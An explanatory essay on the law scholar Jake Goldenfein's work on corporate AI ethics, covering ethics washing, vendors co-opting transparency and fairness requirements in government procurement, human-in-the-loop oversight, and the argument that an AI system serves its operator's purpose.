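# Jake Goldenfein on corporate AI ethics and company incentives

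## 2018 and 2019: the dispute over company AI ethics when Goldenfein was at Cornell Tech

Jake Goldenfein is a law and technology scholar at the University of Melbourne. After completing a doctorate there, Goldenfein held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Digital Life Initiative, a research group at Cornell Tech in New York, and published a first book, *Monitoring Laws*, in 2019. Phenomenal World's contributor's note, *Jake Goldenfein*, dates the move to Melbourne Law School to 2020. Melbourne Law School's *Associate Professor Jake Goldenfein* lists the scholar's fields as platform regulation, data governance, digital surveillance and automated decision-making, the use of software to make or largely determine decisions about people. Goldenfein's recent work covers facial recognition and the "human in the loop", a requirement that a person review or approve an automated system's recommendations.

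During the fellowship, large technology companies were publishing ethical principles for AI, and critics were questioning their worth. Goldenfein's criticism belongs to that dispute. A 2019 chapter on government procurement discusses how vendors can use accountability tools for their own ends, and a 2021 paper with Sebastian Benthall argues that an AI system follows the purpose of its operator. Goldenfein and Benthall are also critical of much existing law. The abstract of their joint Melbourne Law School talk, *Data Science and the need for collective law and ethics*, calls privacy law, property rights in data, consumer protection and the ethics behind them "largely incompatible" with the politics and economics of data science.

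### Google's principles and its council

On 7 June 2018 Google published seven principles for its work on AI. More than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a military project that used AI to assess drone video, and Google had reportedly agreed not to renew the contract, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Google committed to making AI that benefits society, avoids unfair bias, is safe, is accountable to people, respects privacy, meets scientific standards and is made available for uses consistent with the other principles. It also said it would not build weapons, technology likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, or anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern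 its research and products.

Voluntary AI ethics consists of principles, ethics boards and review processes that a company adopts without legal compulsion and can change or drop. Binding rules are duties set by statute, regulation, court or enforceable contract, with a consequence for breach. Google's principles illustrate the difference. Where a technology carried a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", so Google itself decided whether the exclusion applied. It also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time" and attached no penalty to a breach.

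On 26 March 2019 Google added an outside body, the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Walker (2019) announced in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned four council meetings that year on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and a published report of the discussions. Within a week, Time reported, one person had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning to remove James over her positions on gay and transgender people. Bietti (2022), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, gives the number of signatures as 2,556. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it, saying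 that it "can't function as we wanted".

This was only partly ethics washing, which means displaying ethical commitments to win trust or avoid regulation without changing what the company does. Google did change its conduct by giving up a military contract. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) also reported that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning. But a staff revolt got the contract dropped before the principles existed, and a staff petition preceded the end of the council, so the principles themselves played little visible part in these events. The council's end doesn't establish that Google was insincere, but it does show that a company can set up outside ethical advice and remove it nine days later without its principles giving anyone a way to object.

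### The charge of ethics washing

The term was already in use. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traces it to a talk by Chris Marsden in May 2018, and complains that companies and governments present ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. Wagner's example is a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for that.

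Wagner did not want to throw ethics out. A scheme deserves to be taken seriously, on Wagner's account, if it meets six minimum criteria:

- early and regular participation by everyone with a stake
- independent outside oversight
- openness about why decisions were taken
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for the choice
- no use of ethics as a substitute for rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the commitments and the law conflict

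Google's council would have struggled with most of these. Google had picked its members, and they would have given advice four times a year, which is much weaker than oversight. The promised report would have covered the members' discussions, but it would not have had to explain what Google then decided.

Two weeks after the council ended, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge more bluntly to a meeting of university leaders. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) quotes him as saying that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. One target was a $7.5 million gift from Facebook for an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, answered that it owed Facebook nothing and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome". That is a fair test,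 but nobody could apply it in April 2019 because the centre was only a few months old.

The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, describes how the Partnership on AI drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded the Partnership as an industry body. The lab's researchers opposed the scores outright, and they read the draft as treating bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, wrote privately of the Partnership that "they water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed a member.

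The same article distinguishes between no legal regulation of a technology, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans its use. It argues that companies favour the first two. While San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed bans on facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with tests for bias. Large firms may even prefer such a law to none, since they can afford the compliance staff. A binding rule can therefore still suit the companies it binds, so making rules binding does not settle the argument. The article's larger claim, that the talk of ethical AI was a lobbying strategy, goes further than its evidence supports, and much of that evidence comes from one laboratory and one industry body. The article acknowledges that some of the research is useful.

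Other critics wanted both company structures and legal regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) found that internal governance was failing at most technology companies, and called for government regulation, employee representatives on boards of directors and external ethics boards. Google tried an external ethics board a few months later. Bietti warns of the opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which imprecise attacks on ethics washing end up dismissing moral reasoning itself.

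Goldenfein's co-written work from his Cornell Tech years examined a different aspect of company power. *Private Companies and Scholarly Infrastructure* (Goldenfein, Benthall and colleagues, 2019), presented at an Amsterdam workshop on corporate funding of research, discussed Google Scholar. In the later version, *Google Scholar*, Goldenfein and Griffin (2022) argue that a free but opaque company tool has become central to how academics evaluate one another, reducing their autonomy. No co-authored Goldenfein report on ethics and incentives in industry AI could be found, and neither the University of Melbourne's *A/Prof Jake Goldenfein* nor *Jake Goldenfein* on dblp, a computing bibliography, lists one.

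### The case for company leadership

Jade Leung (2019) argued in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* that governments would not do better than companies at governing AI in the early years. The text is the transcript of a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Leung uses "governance" broadly to mean the norms, processes and institutions that steer actors towards solving a shared problem, which includes product standards as well as laws.

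Leung first accepts the usual case for states, which is that only they can legislate, they have the best claim to legitimacy, and their mandate is to supply public goods that nobody else will. But legislation treats a technology as fixed, and AI changes quickly. Governments also lack the in-house expertise to judge where an uncertain technology is heading, so they either overregulate out of fear or do too little too late. They also have no authority beyond their borders. Leung's second proposition is that AI labs have none of these handicaps, because they see developments first and already work across many countries.

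Leung defends the third proposition by arguing that the pursuit of profit gives companies reasons to act well. Badly designed regulation is expensive, as biotechnology firms learned from blanket bans on some products, so a firm does better to deliver early what a regulator would eventually demand. Backlash drives away customers and staff, and in the long run, firms "rely on the world existing". Companies have also acted before governments in the past. Makers of synthetic DNA, for example, began screening orders for malicious use on their own initiative, and US policy followed a couple of years later.

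The DNA case is good evidence that voluntary practice can come first and law can build on it. The argument from costly regulation is weaker. Firms will behave well to avoid regulation only if regulators might act, so the weaker states are (the first proposition), the weaker this motive becomes (the third). Metzinger also complained of this motive. A firm can forestall regulation by fixing the problem or by only appearing to fix it, which is usually cheaper.

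When the audience pressed, Leung acknowledged that public pressure sometimes fails, and that some companies do not care and "can get away with it". Leung also acknowledged that companies are not democratic, but was willing to accept that in exchange for speed and better-designed mechanisms. Leung called the question of recourse if the labs went wrong "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve". Binding rules are supposed to provide that recourse, so its absence is a large gap.

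### Slee on incentives and guardrails

Tom Slee, who worked at the software company SAP, took up the same question about incentives, though not in reply to Leung. Slee's chapter for an Oxford handbook, *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI*, is dated 31 March 2019, in the middle of the Google council's nine days. Slee also wrote *Private Sector AI* (2019), an essay subtitled "Ethics and Incentives".

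The chapter mostly sets bias aside. Slee uses "algorithm" to mean any automated system that classifies, scores, rates or ranks. Better data and outside audits may fix a biased algorithm, but a harder problem starts when an algorithm is good enough that everybody uses it, because people who care how it sorts them will change what they show it. Whether they bother depends on how hard the change is, how far it alters the result, and how much the result matters to them. For example, a filter that picks job applicants by their degrees works only as long as weak applicants find a degree harder to get than strong ones do, because otherwise a degree doesn't separate the two groups. Small trials will not reveal the problem, since nobody games a system that decides very little.

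To keep the algorithm accurate, its owner therefore adds what Slee calls guardrails, which are rules about what users may do. They are closer to YouTube's community guidelines than to Google's AI principles. Slee's main example is YouTube Kids. Video makers worked out what the recommendation system rewarded and produced it in bulk, including at least 17 million versions of one nursery song. The system promoted videos that broke YouTube's guidelines until people complained. After an essay by the writer James Bridle drew wide attention to the stranger videos, YouTube removed channels for breaking its family-friendly rules. Johnny Tanner, who ran one of them, said that he had done "whatever it took to please the algorithm".

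The company now has an algorithm that earns money from certain behaviour and a rule that condemns it, and can describe itself by whichever is more convenient. It has a financial reason to keep the gap between them wide, so it is tempted less to break its guardrails than to leave them unenforced until that becomes expensive. Airbnb described itself as a community of people who occasionally share their own homes, but nothing in its systems stopped a host from running many listings or letting them 365 nights a year. When New York City threatened restrictions, Airbnb expelled a thousand hosts, which Slee describes as code being "overruled by brand".

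Slee also finds subtler forms of the same temptation. Uber drivers complained of "phantom requests", which vanished before they could respond and damaged their chances of a bonus. Uber blamed the network and promised a fix, which turned a question about its treatment of drivers into one about a software bug. Companies can also shape what outsiders know by releasing data selectively to academics. And once a company becomes part of a city's transport system, the city cannot easily stop relying on it.

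Slee concludes that market forces alone will not close the gap, because platforms gain by taking ownership of a problem, which wards off regulation, but gain little by solving it. Slee proposes revisiting Section 230, the US provision that frees platforms from much responsibility for what their users post. Competition rules might separate infrastructure from the services that run on it, as airports are separate from airlines. Slee also points to criminal courts, which strictly limit statistical evidence of guilt, and to Wikipedia, a non-profit that has suffered much less from these problems, though Slee can only guess why.

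Slee's argument weakens Leung's third proposition most. Both writers think that public pressure moves companies, but in Slee's examples companies respond late and change only what has embarrassed them. His argument also weakens the second proposition, because the inside knowledge that would make a company a well-informed governor also helps it hide its failures.

The first proposition remains almost entirely intact. The case for outside policing requires that a legislature could write a good rule for a recommendation system, and write it in time, but Slee shows neither. The evidence also comes from selected cases, mostly consumer platforms, and a laboratory building advanced AI may face different incentives. The chapter makes no point similar to Leung's that firms need a functioning world.

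Some of Slee's examples involve no profit motive. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child services predict abuse and neglect, can give a family a higher risk score for having had contact with social services, so some families avoid services that might help them. Transferring a system from a company to a public agency would remove the temptation to profit from the gap, but the rest of the problem Slee describes would remain.

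## 2019: how vendors can turn accountability tools to their own ends

Public agencies often buy the software they use to score people, and that software can reflect the interests of the company that sells it. Goldenfein (2019), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Decision-Making Accountability*, advises the officials who buy it. The chapter appeared in *Closer to the Machine*, an e-book by eight experts launched in August 2019 by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the information and privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria.

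### Why accountability has to start with the purchase

Goldenfein first asks who really makes an automated decision. When an official refuses someone a benefit, that person can ask the official for reasons, and a court can test them. A machine learning system works from patterns in past data instead of written rules. The bureaucrats and engineers who build the model, curate the data and fit the system into the institution therefore do much of the deciding before any case arrives. Goldenfein writes that the accountability that used to attach to the official has "already been displaced" into their choices.

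Suppose a welfare department buys a tool to flag benefit payments for investigation. People have already chosen which past investigations the tool learned from, defined an overpayment, and set the score that triggers a flag. The officer who later opens the file can disagree with one flag, but cannot see or reverse those choices.

This is why Goldenfein calls reliance on a human in the loop "entirely deficient" and wants officials to settle transparency and accountability during procurement, while they are still specifying the system and setting its parameters. His argument shows that even an officer with enough time and authority cannot answer for the tool's design. But "entirely" is too strong, because such an officer could still notice that the tool had confused two people with the same name.

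In OVIC's summary of the e-book's themes, humans can justify their decisions but AI systems often cannot, and existing laws on product liability and consumer protection may already be enough. Goldenfein, by contrast, identifies people earlier in the process who can be held to account, which is more useful to a buyer. The optimism about existing law comes from the book as a whole, and it is hard to reconcile with the criticism of consumer protection that Goldenfein later made with Benthall.

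### What the buyer asks for and what the vendor supplies

An official who wants an accountable system can specify that it be transparent, fair or explainable. Goldenfein warns that each of these has limits in machine learning, and that officials who don't understand the limits will lose power to vendors, who use "trade secrets and market power in deeply problematic ways". Goldenfein calls this danger corporate co-option, meaning that a company uses an accountability tool, such as an explanation or fairness test, to serve its own interests. The abstract gives the warning in general terms. The welfare department can illustrate how it might work in practice, though the details are inferences, not Goldenfein's.

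A department that asks for transparency might want the source code, the training data and the finished model. The vendor could offer only the code, under a confidentiality agreement. But the training code reveals little about why the model flagged a particular payment, since that depends on the numerical weights the model learned from the data. A vendor that keeps the weights and data as trade secrets can still advertise a transparent product, while the person under investigation learns nothing. The department could insist on more, but it has little bargaining power if only two or three firms sell such tools and each has plenty of other customers.

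Explainability has a similar weakness. If the department asks for reasons for every flag, the vendor might supply a short list of the factors that counted most, such as a recent change of address. Software often produces these lists by approximating the model, so a readable list can misdescribe how the model reached its score. An outsider would need access to the model to check, and the vendor can refuse it. Even an inaccurate list may make officers more willing to accept the flag, which benefits the vendor. A dominant vendor can also sell every customer the same explanation feature, even where the law requires a different kind of reasons.

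The buyer can get exactly the fairness the contract asked for and still have a problem. Suppose the department runs the tool on two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people were overpaid, and in group B, 20 were. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who were overpaid and 10% of those who weren't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases flagged (80%) | 40 | 16 |
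| Other people wrongly flagged (10%) | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| All flags | 45 | 24 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 67% |

The vendor can truthfully call this fair because the system catches the same share of overpaid people in each group and falsely accuses the same share of everyone else. A lawyer for group B can also truthfully call it unfair, because one in three flags against that group is wrong, compared with one in nine for group A.

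When true cases are more common in one group and the tool makes some false accusations, equal catch and false-flag rates produce flags of unequal reliability. The ratio of right flags to wrong ones equals the tool's catch rate divided by its false-flag rate (80 over 10, or 8), multiplied by the ratio of true cases to other people in the group. Group A has 50 of each, so it gets eight right flags for every wrong one. Group B has 20 true cases and 80 other people, so it gets two. The vendor could raise the share of right flags in group B to group A's 89% by cutting group B's wrong flags from eight to two, which leaves 16 right out of 18. But then an innocent person would face a 2.5% risk of being flagged in group B and a 10% risk in group A, and the tool would fail the equal-rates measure it used to pass.

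So a contract that requires only a "fair" system lets the vendor pick the measure after seeing the results. Slee's platforms could similarly choose how to describe themselves. If the vendor also keeps the counts for each group confidential, outsiders cannot calculate the less flattering figure. This differs from ethics washing, because the vendor may have run a real test and reported it honestly. Neither measure shows whether the department should use software to flag people at all. Goldenfein also wants the public sector to develop the skills to judge whether a system is "useful and desirable" in the first place.

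### How much a contract can do

Other legal scholars were looking to procurement. In *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, Coglianese and Lampmann (2021) treat it as a form of AI governance and list issues for a contract to settle, including trade secrets, data security, impact statements, audits and public participation. Such clauses are binding, so an agency can enforce a vendor's promise of an audit.

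*Procurement as Policy*, a law article, is more doubtful about ordinary government purchasing practices, which it calls a mismatch for machine learning. It recommends "contestable design", which exposes the value judgements in a system and keeps people involved as it develops. This is a useful correction to any reading of Goldenfein that treats a good specification as enough. If the vendor retrains the welfare tool a year after the sale, the fairness figures in the contract may no longer describe it.

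Goldenfein's remedy is a large investment in public-sector skills, which seems needed. Neural Horizons' *The Procurement Blindfold* reports a 2025 study of US cities in which purchasing staff often did not know what to ask vendors and struggled with the answers they got. Skills help less against market power, because an expert buyer can recognise and refuse a bad offer from a dominant vendor but may have no other supplier.

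### Human review and "Lost in the Loop"

Lawmakers have meanwhile kept relying on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how widely the idea has spread. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa have similar default bans. Brazil and Québec, among others, allow fully automated decisions but require protections for the people affected. An organisation can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

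Goldenfein returned to the subject in "Lost in the Loop: Who Is the 'Human' of the Human in the Loop?", a chapter in *Global Governance by Data* (2026), a Cambridge University Press collection on rule by data and algorithm. A related paper, Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026), cites the chapter and offers one way to answer the question in the chapter's title. In the paper, Goldenfein asks why human oversight remains "an entrenched regulatory orthodoxy" when its usual justifications are so hard to support. Oversight is supposed to improve a system's performance, preserve human agency and make somebody responsible. Goldenfein reads the research as showing that it does not improve performance, cannot put people in charge of the automation, and makes the wrong people responsible.

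Goldenfein argues that oversight is useful to the organisations that have to provide it. The law may require a human as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". In the hypothetical welfare department, these might be the officer who signs the debt notice, the technician who watches the system run, and a contractor's employee who cleans up records before the department sees them. The officer can be blamed for a threshold that somebody else set, while the person who receives the notice may not know that the contractor's employee was involved. Managers can choose among such arrangements to trade off compliance, efficiency and liability, so Goldenfein calls the legal requirement itself a "managerial instrument".

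This goes further than the 2019 chapter, where the vendor turns a tool that an official requested to its own ends. Here the law requires the tool, but an organisation may comply fully and still use it in its own interest to decide who gets blamed.

The evidence against human review is less settled than Goldenfein suggests. Goldenfein relies on studies that "consistently" find no improvement in performance, but also criticises this literature for generalising from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". If the experiments are too artificial to generalise from, they cannot show that review fails everywhere. It is safer to conclude that the value of review depends on the job the human actually has, as one would also expect from dividing review into legal forms.

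Others share the doubts without drawing the same lesson:

- Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a work that Goldenfein cites, warn policymakers against the trap of simply inserting a person to cure a machine's faults. They add that the law already affects whether people stay in the loop, often badly.
- Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate token monitoring from a single human action at the end and from continuous interaction. They find an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining the AI technically, and they warn of human "scapegoating".
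- Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones and so ignore an AI's advice just when it would help most. Decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

Himmelreich's remedy makes procurement matter more, although it sounds like the opposite of Goldenfein's. Deferring to the tool makes sense only if its advice is better than the officer's judgement, and somebody has to establish that before the department commits to the tool. If the department relies on the vendor's own tests for this, it faces the 2019 problem again, because the vendor can turn those tests to its own ends.

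### Supply chains and the right to information

In March 2024, Goldenfein raised these concerns in a talk at Victoria's Parliament House to information and privacy commissioners from Australia and New Zealand, the regulators who enforce access to government information. According to Campbell (2024), in *Dr Jake Goldenfein invited to present on AI in government decision-making*, he discussed how outsourcing, human oversight requirements and AI software supply chains affect transparency, and in particular how the supply chains frustrate the rules on access to information.

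It isn't hard to see how they might. A department may buy its tool from one firm, which builds on a model from a second and runs it on the computers of a third. A freedom-of-information request goes to the department, which may hold a user manual and a contract but no record of how the model was trained. The department can then answer honestly and still leave the applicant with very little. (This mechanism is an inference from the subject of the talk.)

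### What Australian agencies disclosed

Supply chains matter less if agencies don't disclose the automation they already control. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published a report on whether they do, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. It covers 23 federal agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. OAIC staff searched each agency's website in October 2025, much as a member of the public might.

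The agencies were already under binding rules. The Freedom of Information Act 1982 obliges them to publish certain information without waiting for a request:

- Section 8(2)(c) covers an agency's functions, including its powers to make decisions that affect the public.
- Section 8(2)(j) covers "operational information", which section 8A defines as information that helps the agency make such decisions or recommendations.
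- Section 8B requires the agency to keep what it publishes up to date.
- Section 10 protects people from prejudice under an unpublished rule or practice if they could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it.

The OAIC considers the use of automated decision-making to be operational information, but its guidelines did not mention the subject at the time. Section 10 does set a consequence for failing to disclose this information, but a person who has never heard of the software will struggle to invoke that section.

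Four of the 23 agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automated decision-making: the Australian Taxation Office, Services Australia and the departments responsible for veterans and for health. Nine more referred to it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the four was clear about how it used the software, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it.

The 17% is not a compliance rate, because agencies with the authority to automate may not use it, and OAIC did not ask them what they actually did. It found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two more agencies, though its agency-by-agency results seem to show three. So more than half of the agencies known or likely to use the software disclosed it. The more damaging result is that all four agencies that disclosed using automation failed to adequately explain how they used it.

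One agency stated that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making "without human oversight". The OAIC then found that the agency's online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but readers would not have learned about the portal's automation from it. The agency was able to use human oversight as a reassurance without a vendor's help.

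Trade secrets can't explain most of the silence either. The Attorney-General's Department has said that most federal automated decision-making uses fairly simple rule-based systems, such as a formula for a rate of payment. The review therefore tests Goldenfein's argument about machine learning only indirectly, but it shows that public bodies can be opaque without a company's help, even under a statute more than forty years old.

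The regulator responded by publishing revised guidelines on 27 July 2026, with a new section on automated decision-making and AI, according to OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30* (2026). During the consultation, the Department of Education objected in *Consultation on revisions to part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* that the draft would "significantly change" what agencies publish. The Australian Taxation Office complained that it would soon face three publication duties, each under a different Act. One comes from the Privacy Act, which from 10 December 2026 requires privacy policies to specify the kinds of significant decisions that software substantially makes, and the personal information involved.

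A royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully averaged people's incomes to claim back welfare payments, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It called for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. In May 2026 the Attorney-General's Department (2026) said such a framework was still under consideration. If the law comes to require agencies to open up their algorithms, those that bought their systems will need contracts that let them comply.

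## 2020 and 2021: why an AI system follows the purpose of its operator

A contract can force a vendor to open up its software, but the buyer still decides what the software is for. *Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of Social Systems* treats that decision as the central question of AI ethics. Goldenfein wrote the paper with Sebastian Benthall, a research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute who applies computational methods to the political economy of information. They presented it in May 2021 at the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), in a session called "The Politics of AI".

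They conclude, in the abstract in AIES's *Paper session 3* (2021), that an AI can be "only as ethical as the purpose of the social system" behind it. The social system might be a company, a government department or a club, together with its machines. If they are right, a company can adopt excellent principles and run honest fairness tests, and its AI will still be no more ethical than the company's goals.

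### From limited reasoning to shareholder value

The argument starts with two ideas of what an agent is. Liberal regulation, in the authors' sense, is law built on individual privacy and autonomy, public markets and a measure of state-guaranteed equality. It assumes that people can work out and defend their own interests, given some legal support. The notice of the pair's talk at Melbourne Law School describes a rival idea, "utility-maximizing agency", on which computer science, cognitive psychology, operations research and statistics converged during the 20th century. An agent of this kind scores possible outcomes and picks the action it expects to score highest. Such an agent need not be a person, and a company with enough data and computing power fits the definition better than any of its customers do.

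The next step concerns bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for the limits on people's time, information and powers of calculation. Benthall and Goldenfein argue that organisations use AI to exceed the bounded rationality of individuals, and of each other. To use an example that is not theirs, someone booking a hotel might compare five, while the booking site has records of millions of earlier bookings and can predict which five to show and in what order. A rival site with fewer records will predict less well and lose customers, which leaves it with fewer records still. This is one way that markets can consolidate in private hands, which is the next step in Benthall and Goldenfein's argument.

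According to the talk notice, platforms have also made individuals public and the market private, reversing the usual arrangement. In a street market, anyone can see the prices, but nobody knows why a customer walked past a stall. A platform records the customer walking past and keeps secret the rules that decide which stalls the customer sees. The result, according to the abstract, is an unequal hierarchy of control that operates mainly for shareholder value, the financial return to a company's owners. An AI system that such a company runs will serve the same purpose.

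The talk notice overstates corporate power when it claims that the new idea of agency, combined with neoliberal law, "guarantees" the supremacy of corporations over individuals. The video makers in Slee's chapter worked out what YouTube's recommendation system rewarded and exploited it for years. Organisations also don't always have one purpose. Google's staff got it to give up a military contract, which is hard to explain by shareholder value alone.

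Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) make a similar but more cautious argument in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*. They describe people and AI components working through a platform as a "social machine", which can count as a goal-driven agent "under certain conditions". Benthall and Goldenfein's argument needs some conditions too, because without them "the purpose of the system" may just mean the aims of whichever faction prevailed in the company's most recent internal dispute.

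### One predictor under two purposes

For example, suppose a video service's software accurately predicts how long a viewer will watch each video and how the viewer will rate it afterwards.

| | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Predicted rating out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Rank at a company paid by the minute | First | Second |
| Rank at a members' body that goes by ratings | Second | First |

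The two operators could run the same software on the same data. A more accurate predictor would not help the viewer of X, because the company already knows the viewer will regret watching it.

The example also exposes a weakness in the argument. Suppose an operator scores each item as its minutes plus *w* times its rating. X then scores 10 + 2*w* and Y scores 4 + 8*w*, so Y ranks first whenever *w* is greater than 1. A company that earns money only from advertising by the minute sets *w* at zero. But a company that sells subscriptions may find that people cancel when they regret how they spent their evenings. If one extra rating point is worth more to it than one extra minute, it will serve its shareholders by ranking Y first.

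So we can't tell what an AI system will do from the company's pursuit of shareholder value alone. We also need to know how the company earns its money, which customers or lawmakers can sometimes change. The original claim still holds in a weaker form, that a company with this purpose will treat people well as long as doing so is profitable. Leung relied on the same mechanism but was more confident that good conduct would remain profitable. The operator's purpose also sets only an upper limit on how well a system serves people, because a members' body with the best of intentions will still make bad recommendations if its predictor is bad.

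Korinek and Balwit, in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, distinguish "direct alignment" from "social alignment". Roughly, a directly aligned AI does what its operator wants, and a socially aligned one also respects the interests of everyone else. The video company's predictor is fully aligned in the direct sense. To address failures of social alignment, they propose enforcing existing norms on developers and operators, and designing new norms that apply directly to AI systems. They have more confidence in existing norms than Benthall and Goldenfein do.

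### Why liberal regulation misses the problem

The abstract lists three liberal remedies: privacy and data protection, regulation of public markets, and fairness in AI. The authors object that such remedies support individuals' choices, or equality among individuals, while organisations have moved beyond what individuals can understand or resist. How well each remedy would work at the video service is inferred from that general objection.

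Data protection would let viewers refuse to share their viewing history. Most will click "agree", and the company will go on ranking X first. Even a viewer who refuses may get X, since the company can guess from the behaviour of similar people who agreed. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023), a later paper that Benthall wrote without Goldenfein, points out that a system trained to maximise ad clicks can learn to present an interface that obtains uninformed consent, without anyone intending it. The paper also reports that Belgium's data protection authority found the online advertising industry's standard consent framework in breach of European law. That finding is good evidence that individual consent works badly in practice, although a breach can also be a reason to enforce the law more strictly.

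Market regulation could work better than the authors allow. If viewers can tell that a rival service leaves them happier, competition raises *w*, although splitting the video company in two might only produce two companies that are paid by the minute. Regulators could also make the private market more public. *Algorithmic attention rents*, a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library, proposes that platforms should have to disclose the operating metrics they use to allocate attention and how they make money from it. Disclosure would remove the secrecy that made the market private, because everyone would know that the video service ranks by minutes, but it would not change the ranking.

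The objection is strongest against fairness. If the service shows X first to men and women alike, and its predictions are equally accurate for both, it passes a fairness test even though nobody has compared the viewers' interests with the company's. This can happen without corporate co-option, the problem discussed in the 2019 chapter, because the company can choose the strictest fairness measure and still serve its own purpose.

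Fiduciary law does address purpose. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people it serves. Benthall and Shekman trace such duties back to Hammurabi's Code. Their procedure for a "Fiduciary AI" asks the designer to identify those people, assess their best interests, and keep the system aligned with those interests. A video service with such a duty to its viewers could not rank a video first merely because it earned more. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which systems the law should cover.

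They note that some law-and-economics scholars justify fiduciary duties without appealing to morality, as the terms the parties would have agreed to if bargaining cost nothing. That argument supports a rule about purpose on entirely liberal grounds, which suggests that liberal law has more ways to regulate purpose than the 2021 paper acknowledges, even if legislators have seldom used them against platforms.

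Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, is much more pessimistic and argues that AI is creating "a-legality", a situation in which conventional legal and political institutions cannot restrain its potential for harm. Benthall and Goldenfein's criticism is narrower because it leaves room for law not built around the individual.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, defend democratically governed market economies as the best way to navigate even a far future with transformative AI. They argue that pessimists underestimate the institutional dynamics that allowed liberal societies to avoid previously predicted crises. That record deserves some weight, but the markets in those societies were mostly public, and Benthall and Goldenfein deny that platforms are markets of that kind. Goldstein and Salib also mean something different by liberalism than Benthall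 and Goldenfein do. A democracy could keep its markets and still impose a duty of loyalty on platforms.

### The attention cooperative

If the problem is the operator's purpose, one solution is to create operators with other purposes. Benthall and Goldenfein draw on artificial life, the study of artificial systems that behave like living ones. They want a social system that could "form and maintain its own autonomous purpose". One model is an attention cooperative, an organization run by its members that controls the data flowing to and from them.

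Benthall and Goldenfein's poster lists three features of the cooperative. People belong to it as members instead of using it as customers. It controls both what outsiders learn about members and what information reaches members. It exists for "self-governance of information environment, not remuneration". In the video example, the cooperative might withhold its members' viewing histories from the company and reorder the company's recommendations by rating before members see them.

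Unlike most others, the proposal includes control over what comes in. Janssen and Singh (2022), in *Data intermediary*, define an intermediary as a mediator between those who want to make their data available and those who want to use it. This definition covers only what goes out. They describe a data cooperative as an intermediary that its members own and democratically control. They also cite Benthall and Goldenfein's paper among proposals that enable people to "monetise or otherwise extract value from their data", which fits poorly because the poster rejects payment.

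According to platform.coop's *Data Intermediaries*, many intermediaries help their members sell data. There is a good reason to avoid this, though it is an inference. A cooperative that sold viewing records by the minute would earn more when its members watched more, so it would soon come to favor item X.

A cooperative that doesn't pay its members still has bills, and the poster lists no source of income. The obvious source is dues, since ten thousand members paying $5 a month would raise $600,000 a year, enough for a few engineers. Janssen and Singh mention subsidies for charities and entrance fees for companies that want data, but a cooperative that depends on entrance fees has a reason to please those companies.

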